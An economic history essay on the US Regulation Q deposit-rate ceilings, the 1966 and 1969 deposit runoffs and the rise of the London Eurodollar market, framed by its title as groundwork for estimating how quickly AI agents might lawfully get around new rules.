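# Regulation Q, Eurodollars and Money Market Funds: Estimating How Fast AI Agents Could Erode Rules

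## Deposit-rate ceilings and when they began to bind

Regulation Q was the rule by which the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. The Federal Reserve first issued it in 1933, and the last ceilings on savings and time deposits lapsed in 1986. For about twenty years almost nobody noticed the rule, because few banks wanted to pay more than it allowed. Then market interest rates climbed past the ceilings, and money left for places the rule did not reach, chiefly dollar accounts in London and, later, money market funds. Regulators extended the rule, patched it and in the end gave it up. (The name now belongs to an unrelated rule on bank capital.)

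That history can help estimate how long a government's proposed cap, levy or licence for AI agents would work before people found lawful ways around it. AI agents here means AI systems that trade, sign contracts or take other actions with little step-by-step human direction. Rules on them are too new to provide that evidence. Regulation Q has a long record, and the pressure on it is unusually easy to measure because the ceiling and the market rate were both published. The pressure at any date is the market rate minus the ceiling. The estimate starts from that pressure, then considers each way around the ceiling and the dates when regulators responded. Those dates give lags, which then need adjusting for AI agents, and that adjustment is the least certain step.

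### What the rule covered, and why

American law distinguished three kinds of deposit. Customers could withdraw a demand deposit, such as the money in an ordinary checking account, at any time. A time deposit, such as a certificate of deposit, stayed in the bank for a fixed term of at least 30 days. A savings deposit had no fixed term, and the bank could require 30 days' notice before a withdrawal but seldom did.

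The Banking Act of 1933 prohibited interest on demand deposits and told the Federal Reserve to set maximum rates for savings and time deposits. The prohibition outlasted the ceilings and was repealed one year after an act of July 2010, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Federal Reserve set a single ceiling of 3 per cent for both savings and time deposits, effective on 1 November 1933. At first the ceiling applied only to banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) soon applied similar limits to the other banks it insured, and by early 1936 the two agencies had matched their rules.

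Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) describes two worries behind the law. One was "excess competition", which many people blamed for the bank failures of the Depression. According to this theory, banks in the 1920s had bid against each other for time deposits, then had to buy risky assets to earn the high rates they had promised. Joseph Broderick, then New York's superintendent of banks, declared that "we want no competition on the basis of interest rates in this state again".

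The ban on demand-deposit interest was aimed at an older practice, in which small country banks kept their spare funds on demand at large New York banks that paid interest on them. Critics such as Senator Carter Glass held that this drained money from the interior into stock speculation. When the country banks withdrew their balances together, the New York banks ran short of cash. Koch (2015), in *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters*, cites another justification from Gilbert's *Requiem for Regulation Q* (1986), that cheap deposits would compensate banks for the deposit insurance premiums they now had to pay.

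Historians have since doubted that interest rates deserved so much of the blame. Many banks invested badly in the 1920s, and the balances in New York spread trouble from one bank to another. But branching restrictions had also left most banks undiversified and dependent on big-city banks for services, and many could not borrow from the Federal Reserve System in an emergency because they had not joined it. The reformers of 1933 could have addressed either weakness.

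Some evidence supports the reformers. In *The Administration of Regulation Q*, a history that the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank published in February 1970, Ruebling calculates that banks in 1933 paid about 3.4 per cent on time and savings deposits, roughly twice the yield on prime commercial paper (the short-term IOUs of large companies). That looks like overbidding, but Ruebling points out that it could equally have been a sensible way for banks short of cash to attract it, in which case the ceiling treated a symptom of the shortage. By the 1960s the Federal Reserve rarely relied on the original rationale. When regulators lose interest in a rule's purpose, the rule may fall sooner than it would from avoidance alone.

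### Ceilings against market rates

A ceiling binds when it is below the market rate that deposits would otherwise earn. The most convenient measure of the market rate is the yield on Treasury bills (short-term US government debt), which depositors can buy instead. The rate gap is the market rate minus the ceiling, which is the yearly gain per dollar from leaving a capped account. When the gap is negative, depositors gain nothing by leaving.

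The table compares the ceilings with market rates. The bill rates for 1936 and 1955 come from Federal Reserve History, and the ceilings and yields from 1956 to January 1970 come from Ruebling. The 1974 entry comes from Cook's *Regulation Q and the Behavior of Savings and Small Time Deposits* (1978), and the entries for 1979 to 1982 come from Koch and a 1980 circular from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

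| Date | Deposit | Ceiling (%) | Market rate (%) | Rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Savings | 2.50 | Bills, below 0.25 | Below −2.25 |
| 1936 | Time, under 90 days | 1.00 | Bills, below 0.25 | Below −0.75 |
| 1955 | Savings | 2.50 | Bills, 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 1955 | Time, under 90 days | 1.00 | Bills, 1.75 | +0.75 |
| 1956 | Savings | 2.50 | Bills, 2.67 | +0.17 |
| August 1966 | Savings | 4.00 | Bills, 5.08 | +1.08 |
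| August 1966 | Time, single maturity | 5.50 | Commercial paper, 6.11 | +0.61 |
| December 1969 | Certificates of $100,000 or more, 3 to 6 months | 6.00 | Commercial paper, above 9 | Above +3 |
| 21 January 1970 | Savings | 4.50 | 30-day bills, 7.14 | +2.64 |
| 21 January 1970 | Time under $100,000, six months | 5.00 | Six-month bills, 8.11 | +3.11 |
| 21 January 1970 | Certificates of $100,000 or more, 60 to 89 days | 6.50 | Three-month bills, 8.07 | +1.57 |
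| July 1974 | Savings at banks | 5.00 | Above the ceiling | Positive; 83% of banks at or near the ceiling |
| July 1979 to May 1982 | Small-saver certificates | 11.75 at one setting | Three-year Treasury notes | Widest of the era on Koch's measure |
| June 1980 | Six-month certificates | 7.75 | Bills, when below 7.25 | Below −0.50 |

The ceilings seem to have begun to bind on savings deposits in the 1960s, the date that Cook and Koch both give. Ruebling puts the change in the mid-1950s, and some evidence supports this. In 1956 Treasury bills averaged slightly more than the highest rate a bank could pay, and time and savings deposits at commercial banks grew by 3.3 per cent, against an average of 7.2 per cent a year over the previous four years. Deposits at savings and loan associations, which had no federal ceiling yet, rose 15.6 per cent. However, commercial banks were paying only about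 1.6 per cent on average. Most of them could have offered more and chose not to, so the ceiling cannot have held them back.

Ceilings began to bind earlier on short time deposits than on passbook accounts. From 1936 the Federal Reserve set lower ceilings for shorter terms, reasoning that money a customer could soon withdraw deserved less interest. It kept the limit on deposits of under 90 days at 1 per cent until November 1964, although Treasury bills were paying 1.75 per cent by 1955. For most of a decade, at least, a company depositing cash for a couple of months faced a ceiling well below the market rate, while a household with a passbook account faced hardly any constraint. Demand deposits had a ceiling of zero, so the gap was the full market rate, less the value of any services the bank provided below cost. Any lag measured from the date the rule began to bind can therefore shift by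 ten years depending on which type of deposit is used to set that date.

The Federal Reserve also influenced how tightly the ceilings bound. Between January 1957 and December 1965 the Board of Governors raised them five times, mostly to keep them roughly in line with market rates. After that it was more willing to let market rates rise above them. Ruebling attributes the change to the Board's new view of Regulation Q as a way to restrain bank lending, which works only when the ceilings are below market rates. In April 1968 the Board raised the ceilings only on large certificates, and it made no changes through 1969 as market rates soared. Small time deposits paid at most 5 per cent that year while prices rose by about 6 per cent, so savers who kept their money there lost purchasing power. Because the pressure that drove savers out was partly a policy choice, the case needs caution as a natural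 experiment in how long a cap lasts when rates rise.

The best evidence that the ceilings were binding in 1974 is the share of banks paying the maximum. In July 1973, just after regulators had raised the ceilings, 64 per cent of banks were paying the top rate on savings deposits or close to it. A year later 83 per cent were, and for certificates of one to two and a half years the share was 97 per cent. A bank pays the legal maximum when it fears losing the deposit otherwise. Frank Wille, who chaired the FDIC, had described the start of the squeeze in a September 1973 speech. He noted that consumer deposit rates at most insured institutions were at or near the maximum in the first half of that year, and that the gap between open-market rates and what those institutions could pay had widened substantially (Wille, 1973).

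By 1980 the ceilings varied so much by type of deposit that they bound some savers and not others. The ceiling on six-month certificates moved with the bill rate. According to the Dallas circular, it stayed at 7.75 per cent whenever bills yielded less than 7.25, so it was designed to sit above the market rate. But these certificates required $10,000. Savers with less could buy small-saver certificates, which Koch says came in lots of $500 to $1,000, with caps that regulators adjusted from time to time. On his measure, the ceilings bound hardest from 1979 to 1982.

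### Who gains by leaving

A positive rate gap is not enough to make someone move. Finding out about Treasury bills takes time, buying them costs a fee, and the bank offers conveniences the bill does not, including, in these years, free checking and the occasional toaster. A depositor gains by leaving when

balance × rate gap × years away > cost of switching.

On 21 January 1970, a small saver with $1,000 in a savings account earned 4.50 per cent, while 30-day bills paid 7.14 per cent. Moving the money into bills would have earned an extra $26.40 a year. If the fees and trouble of moving came to $50 (an invented but plausible figure), the saver would have needed nearly 23 months to break even, assuming the gap lasted.

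A corporate treasurer with $1 million in certificates of 60 to 89 days faces a smaller gap, because large certificates had a higher ceiling. That ceiling, 6.50 per cent, was 1.57 points below the 8.07 per cent yield on three-month bills. Moving to bills would still earn the treasurer an extra $15,700 a year. If switching costs $1,000, twenty times the saver's cost, the treasurer recovers it in 23 days.

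The treasurer had more incentive to switch, even though the saver had the stronger grievance. Switching pays for itself within a year if the balance exceeds the switching cost divided by the rate gap, which is about $1,900 for the saver and $64,000 for the treasurer. The saver's $1,000 was below that threshold, while the treasurer's $1 million was far above it.

The events of 1969 are consistent with this. Banks began the year with about $24 billion in large certificates and had lost more than half of that by December. Total time and savings deposits fell by $10.7 billion, less than the $13 billion drop that Ruebling reports for large certificates alone, so the remaining deposits together must have stayed roughly level or grown a little, though far more slowly than in 1968. Households did respond, and Ruebling notes stronger demand for Treasury bills in denominations of $1,000 and $5,000,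 but the large depositors' money had already left.

Large depositors moved first partly because their certificates were easy to leave. First National City Bank of New York launched negotiable certificates in February 1961, and a government securities dealer announced at the same time that it would make a market in them. A holder could therefore sell at any time, or let a short certificate mature. Treasurers had low switching costs per dollar as well as large balances, and we cannot separate the two effects using the 1969 figures. The distinction hardly matters for predicting who moves first, since the two advantages usually occur together. It matters a good deal for predicting what happens when a new product makes switching easy for everyone, because small balances then become worth moving too.

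As a result, savers moved money out of banks and thrifts and into market securities, which economists called disintermediation. Thrifts were the savings banks and savings and loan associations that took small deposits and lent mainly for housing. Cook tracked this shift from 1973. Quarterly changes in commercial banks' savings deposits and time deposits of under a year ranged from a loss of about $1 billion to a gain of about $14 billion, depending mainly on the gap between short-term market rates and the ceiling.

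An episode from late 1977 in Cook's data complicates the simple test. The gap reopened only slightly, yet growth in these deposits dropped sharply. Cook attributes this to interest-sensitive money that had flowed into the banks over the previous year and a half, while bills paid less than the ceiling, and left at the first opportunity. People who have switched once know how to do it, so switching again takes less effort, and a gap too small to have moved them in 1966 will move them in 1977. If that is right, a rule that people have gotten around once will probably erode faster the next time, even if the incentive to get around it is the same.

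### The credit crunch of 1966

The first serious trouble came when the Board raised a ceiling. In December 1965 it lifted the maximum rate on all time deposits to 5.5 per cent and left the maximum on savings deposits at 4 per cent. It expected banks to raise their rates moderately, but many large banks went straight to the new maximum and drew deposits away from the thrifts.

Thrifts could not easily match them because their money was in long-term mortgages at older, lower rates. Paying more to every depositor meant paying out more than the mortgages brought in. Banks held shorter loans and could reprice them. According to Cook, thrift deposits grew 11.1 per cent in 1964, and bank time and savings deposits grew 10.0 per cent. In 1965 the figures were 8.3 and 14.7 per cent. In the first three quarters of 1966, they were 3.8 and 10.7 per cent at an annual rate. With less money coming in, thrifts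 made fewer mortgages, and people began to speak of a "credit crunch".

Market rates then rose above what banks could pay as well. In July, to slow lending, the Board cut the ceiling on time deposits payable on more than one date to 5 per cent, or 4 per cent for the shortest maturities. By August commercial paper yielded 6.11 per cent, and the growth of time and savings deposits had slowed substantially. According to Hendrickson's history of American banking crises, quoted in *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters* (Koch 2014, an earlier version of the 2015 study), the Federal Reserve refused to raise the ceiling on large time deposits, banks found it hard to keep lending, and by the third quarter nonfinancial businesses had lost access to the commercial loan market.

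Federal Reserve History blames the ceiling that was raised in 1965, while Hendrickson blames the one that was kept low in 1966. Both can be right, because home buyers suffered when banks could offer depositors more than thrifts could, and companies suffered when market rates rose above what banks could offer. In both stages, money moved within months of a better offer appearing, faster than regulators had expected.

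The 1966 credit crunch frightened policymakers. The Federal Reserve planned emergency loans to institutions outside the banking system, including savings and loans, though it never made any. In September 1966, Congress extended the ceilings to thrifts. Market rates eased in early 1967 and deposit inflows returned to their earlier pace, which relieved the strain for a while but left its cause in place.

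### What binding ceilings did to bank lending

Most evidence on 1966 and 1969, like that just described, combines national totals with a narrative explanation. Koch used data on individual banks. He assembled about two million balance sheets that insured commercial banks in the United States filed with their regulators from the end of 1959 to the end of 2014. His main estimates use roughly 1.16 million of these, up to the first quarter of 1986.

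The outcome is the growth of a bank's total loans over the previous year. The main explanatory variable is a version of the rate gap, the yield on three-year Treasury notes minus the ceiling on three-year bank deposits. Koch sets the gap to zero whenever the ceiling is above the market yield. From July 1979 he uses the more generous caps on substitutes such as small-saver certificates, and from May 1982, when banks could sell a deposit with no ceiling, he sets the gap to zero. The regression controls for the bank's recent loan growth, size, capital, cash and securities, as well as output growth, inflation and changes in the federal funds rate, the overnight rate through which the Federal Reserve conducts policy.

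When the market rate stood one percentage point above the ceiling, banks' loan growth was lower by 0.15 to 0.27 points, depending on the specification, with a standard error of 0.02. This is a modest effect. Over the years of Regulation Q the gap averaged 0.71 on this measure, which implies loan growth lower by between a tenth and a fifth of a point. Even a gap of three points would take off less than one point directly, whereas Ruebling reports that growth in total bank credit fell from 11 per cent in 1968 to 2.5 per cent in 1969. (The comparison is a little unfair to Koch's figure, because slower lending in one quarter also feeds into the next through the terms for past growth.)

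The larger effect appeared when the Federal Reserve tightened policy while the ceilings were already binding. With a gap of one point, a one-point rise in the federal funds rate was associated with loan growth 0.31 to 0.41 points lower. With no gap, the same regressions associated that rise with slightly faster loan growth. So the ceilings mattered most when rates were rising, which fits the switching test because depositors already close to leaving are the ones who respond to the next increase.

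The pattern for rising rates holds up well. When Koch extends the sample to 2014, the interaction between the gap and the policy rate barely changes, from between −0.65 and −0.77 to between −0.61 and −0.72. The direct effect is less robust and shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.14 points. The very small standard errors also overstate the precision of the estimates. Koch allows for errors that persist within each bank, but the rate gap has a single value per quarter for all banks. The estimates therefore effectively rest on about a hundred quarterly observations, and anything else that squeezed lending in those quarters could account for part of the estimated effect. He also assumes that the ceilings changed the supply of loans but not the demand for them.

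Koch's findings on bank size are mixed. According to the abstract, size mitigated the effects, and the earlier version argues that large banks were better placed to offer customers alternatives to deposits. The estimates support this for the combined effect with rising policy rates, but the direct effect was greater at the largest banks. At a gap of one point, they lost about 0.4 points of loan growth, against 0.15 to 0.27 for a bank of median size. One possible explanation, based on the switching test, is that large banks held the large deposits, which left first. This is a guess, because Koch's data cover balance sheets and not depositors.

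Bank lending can also fall without total credit falling. In 1969, large certificates of deposit shrank by $13 billion while commercial paper outstanding grew by $11.5 billion. Companies that would have borrowed from banks were borrowing from the banks' former depositors, at rates no regulator had set. Ruebling concluded that the ceilings probably didn't affect total credit and changed only who got it and on what terms, with small savers and home buyers among the losers. Banks, meanwhile, had started looking for funds that did not count as deposits.

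## How dollar deposits moved to London

The banks turned to their own London branches, among other places. A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit at a bank or branch outside the United States. The name predates the euro and is unrelated to it. In *The Euro-Dollar Market* (1969), the economist Milton Friedman compared Eurodollars with dollar deposits in Chicago. Both are banks' promises to pay dollars. The location matters mainly because it determines which regulations the bank must follow. A Chicago bank in the Federal Reserve System could not pay more interest than Regulation Q allowed, and it had to hold reserves against its deposits. A London bank taking dollar deposits faced neither requirement.

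### One deposit, followed through the books

Suppose a US company has a $10 million certificate of deposit at a New York bank, paying 6.25 per cent. When the certificate matures, the company asks for a better rate. The bank is willing to pay more, but 6.25 per cent is the legal maximum. That limit doesn't apply to the bank's London branch, so the company deposits the $10 million there.

The branch now owes the company $10 million. The head office, which has kept the money all along, owes the branch the same amount, and this debt is the loan back to New York. The table shows the change using Friedman's figures for a bank that starts with $100 million in certificates.

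| $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **New York head office** | | |
| Cash, loans and bonds | 100 | 100 |
| Certificates of deposit | 100 | 90 |
| Owed to London branch | 0 | 10 |
| Required reserves | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| **London branch** | | |
| Claim on head office | 0 | 10 |
| Time deposits | 0 | 10 |

No money crosses the Atlantic. The bank's combined books still show $100 million of assets and $100 million owed to customers. But the company can now earn more than 6.25 per cent, because the ceiling does not apply in London. The bank also no longer has to hold reserves against the deposit. Reserves are the share of deposits that a bank had to keep idle, mostly at the Federal Reserve, and until September 1969 a US bank needed none against debts to its own branches. The head office can therefore lend another $600,000.

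Friedman's example used a foreign company because American companies faced two obstacles by 1969. The Department of Commerce treated the transfer as a foreign investment, which counted against a quota. Under pressure from the Federal Reserve, many banks also refused to take time deposits from US companies at their overseas branches unless the companies could show an "international" purpose.

To get around this official persuasion, the company deposited its dollars with a British bank, which deposited them with (or lent them to) the American bank's London branch. The American bank's head office ended up with the same funds, and the British bank earned business it would not otherwise have had. Friedman said that such persuasion "simply produces hypocrisy and window dressing".

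### What London dollars cost a bank

A bank that sells a $100 certificate at 6 per cent pays $6 a year in interest. If the reserve requirement is also 6 per cent, the bank has only $94 to lend, because reserves then earned nothing. Its cost per usable dollar is

i / (1 − k),

where i is the interest rate on the certificate and k is the reserve requirement. In this case the cost is 6 / 0.94, or 6.38 per cent. A London deposit with no reserve requirement is the cheaper source at any rate below that. The advantage grows as interest rates rise: a certificate at 9 per cent would cost 9.57, so London could offer up to 0.57 points more.

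In October 1970, *American Banker* reported that banks could sell certificates at 6.75 per cent, for a gross cost of 7.125 per cent after allowing for reserves. (The formula gives 7.11 with a 5 per cent reserve requirement and 7.18 with 6 per cent.) Eurodollars cost between 7.75 and 8.125 per cent, which was five-eighths of a point to a full point more. The clipping is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, in the folder *Eurodollars, 1970-73 (1)* from the papers of Arthur Burns, who then chaired the Federal Reserve.

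Banks borrowed so many Eurodollars in 1969 because they could not sell their certificates of deposit. In December 1969 the ceiling on large certificates of three to six months was 6 per cent, while commercial paper paid more than 9 per cent, so almost no treasurer wanted the certificates. The formula still gives a cost of 6.38 per cent, but it assumes that somebody will buy a certificate at rate i. A bank that cannot find buyers has to compare the London rate with the cost of going without the money, which might mean selling bonds at a loss or refusing a loan it had promised to make.

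In 1969, some banks were apparently paying more for their last dollar of funds than their best customers paid to borrow it. Friedman mentions Eurodollar deposits paying 10 per cent or more that year, while banks had charged 8.5 per cent on prime business loans since June, according to Ruebling. Paying that much makes sense only if the banks expected to lose even more money by turning those customers away.

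If banks had been free to sell certificates at 9 per cent, the reserve requirement would have raised their cost to 9.57 per cent, still less than the 10 per cent they paid in London. On that comparison, the ceiling, not the reserve saving alone, sent them to London. But the margin is thin, and banks free to compete would probably have bid certificate rates above 9 per cent.

*Near-Money Premiums, Monetary Policy, and the Integration of Money Markets* (Carlson and Wheelock, 2016) provides better evidence, covering about 800 weeks between July 1963 and October 1979. Carlson and Wheelock measured how far the three-month Eurodollar rate stood above the Treasury bill rate, typically about 1.6 percentage points. The spread was wider when Regulation Q was binding, as expected if banks that could not sell certificates of deposit were bidding for London dollars instead. They found no statistically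 significant effect from changes in reserve requirements, although some of those estimates were very imprecise.

### The certificates banks could not sell

In 1961 First National City Bank launched negotiable certificates of deposit, which treasurers could resell before they matured. By mid-1965 these certificates supplied about 7 per cent of the funds of large US banks.

Resale made it harder for banks to sell new certificates under the ceiling. When market rates rise, the price of an existing certificate falls until its buyer earns the market rate. Once that rate exceeded the ceiling, a treasurer could earn more on a second-hand certificate than the same bank could legally pay on a new one. Carlson and Wheelock use this comparison to test whether the ceiling was binding.

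Certificates were also short-term. Banks had to replace them every few months, so they couldn't wait for market rates to fall, as a bank with five-year deposits could. When the Federal Reserve Board raised the ceiling on deposits of under 90 days in November 1964, Governor Robertson dissented. He expected banks to replace maturing certificates with shorter ones, which would make their deposits more volatile.

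The first test of the rate ceiling came in 1966, when commercial paper paid more than banks were allowed to pay on certificates. Holders who wanted the market rate took their cash at maturity instead of renewing. US banks were already competing actively for Eurodollars, according to contemporary research cited by Carlson and Wheelock, and Eurodollars were becoming an important part of their short-term funding.

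London had also just become more attractive to depositors. Most Eurodollar deposits were not negotiable, so depositors could not recover their money before the term ended. In May 1966, as *Eurodollars A Working Survey* records, banks in London began issuing negotiable dollar certificates of deposit. This was five years after the certificates were invented in New York and a few months before the squeeze.

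After a lull in 1967, the runoff of 1969 was much larger. Between 1 January and 31 July, US banks' certificates of deposit fell by $9.3 billion, while the amount they owed their overseas branches rose by $8.6 billion. Friedman thought it was no coincidence that the two numbers were so close. On these figures, banks replaced 92 cents of every dollar they lost over the seven months.

The amounts outstanding show how quickly the borrowing built up. The January figure is the July total in *Eurodollars A Working Survey* minus the rise of $8.6 billion. The other two figures come from the Burns papers and cover 18 banks. They also include loans and other assets that the banks had sold to their branches.

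| Date | US banks' borrowing from foreign branches | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1969 | All banks (calculated) | 6.0 |
| May 1969 | 18 banks | 11.2 |
| 31 July 1969 | All banks | 14.6 |
| September 1970 | The same group, preliminary | 10.9 |

Four banks accounted for 53 per cent of the May total: Chase Manhattan with $2.2 billion, First National City Bank with $1.5 billion, Morgan Guaranty with $1.3 billion and Bankers Trust with $1.0 billion. A bank needed a foreign branch or good connections with foreign banks to replace its lost certificates this way, and most American banks had neither.

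That helps explain why growth in total bank credit slowed sharply that year, even though Friedman argued that the runoff greatly exaggerated how tight money was. He reasoned that banks that swapped certificates for debts to their branches could lend as much as before. This was true of the banks that made the swap, in the months when they could make it freely, but thousands of banks had no London branch, and banks went on losing certificates after July. The Federal Reserve was also slowing the growth of the money supply, so some of the slowdown in lending would have happened without any ceiling.

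### How large the market grew

The size of the whole market is harder to measure than the borrowing of one group of banks. If a company deposits $1 million with one London bank, and that bank places the money with another, together they report $2 million in deposits. The Bank of England's *The euro-currency business of banks in London* explains that a bank taking a deposit from abroad could not tell redeposited money from new money.

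The double counting could be severe. *An Entry of a British Overseas Bank into the Eurodollar Market* (Sugawara, 2016) draws on the archives of the Bank of London and South America (Bolsa). In 1960 Bolsa's London branch immediately redeposited about 80 per cent of the dollars it received with other banks or other Bolsa branches. By 1963 the share was 53 per cent.

Some of the market's growth was real but did not come from money leaving New York. Friedman describes a depositor who moves $1 million to a London bank, which keeps $100,000 in New York as a precaution and lends $900,000. If the borrower pays someone who deposits the $900,000 in London, a second bank can lend $810,000. If every loan comes back as a London deposit, the original $1 million eventually supports $10 million in deposits. If the first borrower keeps the money in New York, deposits stay at $1 million. Friedman expected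 the actual multiple to be close to one because borrowers left little of what they borrowed in London, but even so, the market's size does not measure how many dollars moved to escape Regulation Q.

Subject to those cautions, the growth was rapid. Sugawara puts the foreign-currency liabilities of London banks at about £50 million around 1955, £71 million at the end of 1957 and £1.75 billion at the end of 1964. The last figure, which includes some currencies other than the dollar, was roughly $4.9 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

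For later years, *Bretton Woods and the Growth of the Eurodollar Market* (Restrepo-Echavarría and Grittayaphong, 2022) uses estimates by the Bank for International Settlements that cover banks in eight European countries and remove as much of the double counting as possible. Measured in 2020 dollars, the market grew from $75 billion in 1964 to $264 billion in 1969. Prices rose roughly sevenfold between 1969 and 2020, so the 1969 figure is a little under $40 billion in 1969 dollars. Friedman quotes an estimate of about $30 billion from earlier in 1969, when a newspaper was reporting that US banks had taken $13 billion of it. American banks' borrowing at its peak could therefore have accounted for something like half the market.

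### Did Regulation Q start it?

Regulation Q doesn't explain the earliest Eurodollar deposits well, though Friedman called it the most important of the regulations that stimulated the Eurodollar market. In *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*, Walter Wriston (2007) also wrote that American controls on interest rates had perhaps triggered the market. Wriston had run First National City Bank, so he knew the subject well and disliked the ceilings.

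Friedman traced the first substantial deposits after the war to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government wanted dollars, but American authorities had impounded its holdings during the Second World War, so it preferred to keep them where the US government had no control. This explains why one group of depositors might have kept dollars in London at almost any interest rate, but not why London banks wanted the money.

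In *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*, Catherine Schenk (1998) found from archival records that the Midland Bank was collecting dollar deposits by the middle of 1955, earlier than historians had thought. Midland did so because it needed a new source of sterling. Early that year, deposits at Britain's clearing banks (the large high-street banks) fell for the first time since the war, as customers moved money into British Treasury bills, whose yield had risen. Midland could not simply pay depositors more, because the clearing banks belonged to a cartel that limited competition for domestic deposits.

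Midland bid for 30-day dollar deposits at 1.875 per cent. It sold the dollars for sterling and agreed at the same time to buy dollars back later, which protected it if the exchange rate moved. The buyback cost a premium of 2.125 per cent a year. Midland therefore obtained sterling for

1.875 + 2.125 = 4.0 per cent,

when Bank Rate, the Bank of England's official lending rate, was 4.5 per cent.

Regulation Q made this easier. It capped interest on US deposits of under 90 days at 1 per cent, so Midland was offering nearly a percentage point more than any New York bank could. Treasury bills were already paying American investors 1.75 per cent. But Midland could have raised its bid to 2.375 per cent before its sterling cost as much as Bank Rate, so it could have outbid New York banks even if they had been free to match the yield on bills. The trade therefore made sense with or without Regulation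 Q, at least while the price of forward dollars stayed the same.

So the first London bank known to have entered the market was avoiding a limit on deposit rates set by a British cartel agreement. *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* (2022) finds something similar in Italy. The big Italian banks re-established a cartel for loans and deposits in lire in 1954 and left foreign currencies outside it until 1960. Banks had to hold reserves against lire deposits but not against non-residents' deposits of foreign currency. Italian companies wanted cheaper loans than the cartel offered, and the banks used the foreign money to make them. In 1957 and 1958, Italian banks held more of these foreign currency deposits than banks in London.

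London's dollar business grew further after the British government, short of reserves, banned banks in September 1957 from using sterling to finance trade between other countries. Banks that depended on financing such trade turned to dollars. The clearest case is Bolsa, whose new chairman that year, Sir George Bolton, came from the Bank of England and expected the international use of sterling to virtually cease. He set up a new foreign exchange department and told its dealers to find deposits in foreign currencies. Bolsa's London branch held $3.7 million of these deposits in September 1957 and $106.2 million by December 1958.

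A tightening of Regulation Q is unlikely to have caused this surge, because the Federal Reserve had raised most of its ceilings shortly before, in January 1957. The British ban fits the dates much better, but so does Bolton's arrival, which fits them equally well, and we can't tell from one bank how much of the growth was due to him.

Dollar deposits could move to London only because the Bank of England allowed it. Wriston recalled that the Bank left the Eurodollar market alone even when it was controlling sterling. *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* notes that the Bank still tightly regulated inflows of foreign currency. But Schenk considers London's main advantage to be its combination of tight money at home and relative freedom in international finance. The British authorities could restrict sterling lending to protect their reserves and still let London's banks earn money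 from business in foreign currencies.

### What made it grow

The case that Regulation Q drove dollar deposits to London is much stronger after American banks began borrowing Eurodollars. They started in the late 1950s, to replace corporate deposits lost when market rates rose above the ceilings. The Federal Reserve raised several ceilings in January 1962, partly to keep foreign deposits that "might otherwise move abroad in search of higher returns". In 1969, the banks' Eurodollar borrowing surged, almost matching their loss of certificates of deposit dollar for dollar.

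Regulation Q still does not explain the whole expansion. London banks' foreign-currency liabilities grew about 58 per cent a year from the end of 1957 to the end of 1964, when the ceilings were binding only on some deposits and only some of the time. From 1964 to 1969, when the ceilings were much more restrictive, the wider European market grew about 29 per cent a year after inflation. The two measures differ, and fast growth is easier from a small base. But if the ceilings were the main force throughout, we would expect growth to have accelerated more when they tightened.

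In October 1962 Congress exempted foreign governments' deposits from Regulation Q's interest rate ceilings for three years, and later renewed the exemption. The ceilings were then no longer a reason for those governments to prefer London, yet the market kept growing. In any case, nonbank companies were the largest suppliers and borrowers in the market's early years.

Bolsa's deposits fell from $444.7 million to $420.8 million in 1963, the year the Federal Reserve raised its Regulation Q ceilings again. Its staff put its share of the London market at 15.5 per cent in December 1962 and 12.2 per cent a year later, which implies that the market grew by about 20 per cent. Bolsa was losing business to other London banks rather than to New York, so the fall in its deposits is not evidence that the higher ceilings drew dollars back.

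US controls on capital leaving the country also helped the Eurodollar market grow in the 1960s. Friedman lists a tax on foreign securities, "voluntary" limits on bank lending abroad and compulsory controls from January 1968. Foreign companies that could no longer easily borrow dollars in New York could borrow them in London, from banks the controls did not cover. But the investment quota worked against this growth by making it harder for American companies to deposit money in London.

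Friedman ranked the Soviet deposits, Regulation Q and the capital controls without measuring their separate effects, and said he was not attempting an empirical evaluation of the market. He also thought both the interest rate ceilings and the capital controls were unnecessary and undesirable. Because both were tightening in the late 1960s, the market's total growth cannot show how much each contributed. Regulation Q probably explains most of the money that American banks borrowed from the market in 1969, a smaller part of the market's earlier growth, and little of its origin.

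In 1969, American banks could replace $8.6 billion in seven months because London already had dealers, depositors and a settled way of doing business. Midland, Bolsa and others had been building this market for fourteen years, mostly for reasons of their own. A ceiling would probably have lasted longer without such a market nearby.

### Why the market outlived the ceilings

The Federal Reserve suspended the interest rate ceilings on large certificates of deposit in two steps, in 1970 and 1973. If the ceilings were all that kept American banks in London, the first step should have brought many of them back to the United States, since certificates were then the cheaper source of funds.

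In October 1970 Robert Solomon, an adviser at the Federal Reserve, asked seven large New York banks what they planned to do about their Eurodollar borrowing. First National City Bank said Eurodollars were costing it about three-quarters of a percentage point more than certificates of deposit. It planned to cut its Eurodollar borrowing by $300 million that month and by $200 million in each of the next two. Bankers Trust and Irving Trust were also cutting theirs. Manufacturers Hanover, which called its Eurodollar borrowing "sacred", and the other three banks were keeping theirs for the time being.

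Manufacturers Hanover did not believe the suspension of the Regulation Q ceilings was permanent. It had heavy loan commitments and was willing to pay extra for a source of funds that would remain available if the ceilings returned. The extra three-quarters of a point cost $7.5 million a year per $1 billion borrowed. Irving Trust saw no sense in paying to insure against a contingency that nobody could specify, and reported a consensus that the Federal Reserve would not use Regulation Q again as it had in 1969.

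The Federal Reserve had given banks another reason to keep borrowing from London. Its new reserve requirement on Eurodollars was meant to discourage this borrowing, but it exempted each bank's borrowing up to a base, normally its level in May 1969. A bank that let its borrowing fall could lose part of the exemption.

Over the longer run, the difference in reserve requirements was enough to keep London competitive, even after the ceiling had gone. In a Bank of England article, *Some aspects of the determination of euro-currency interest rates*, Johnston compared the cost of three-month money in the domestic and Eurodollar markets after allowing for reserves. When capital could move freely, the difference was close to zero. The Eurodollar rate settled near i / (1 − k), where i is the domestic rate and k is the domestic reserve requirement. At that rate, a depositor earned slightly more in London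 and the bank paid about the same in either place.

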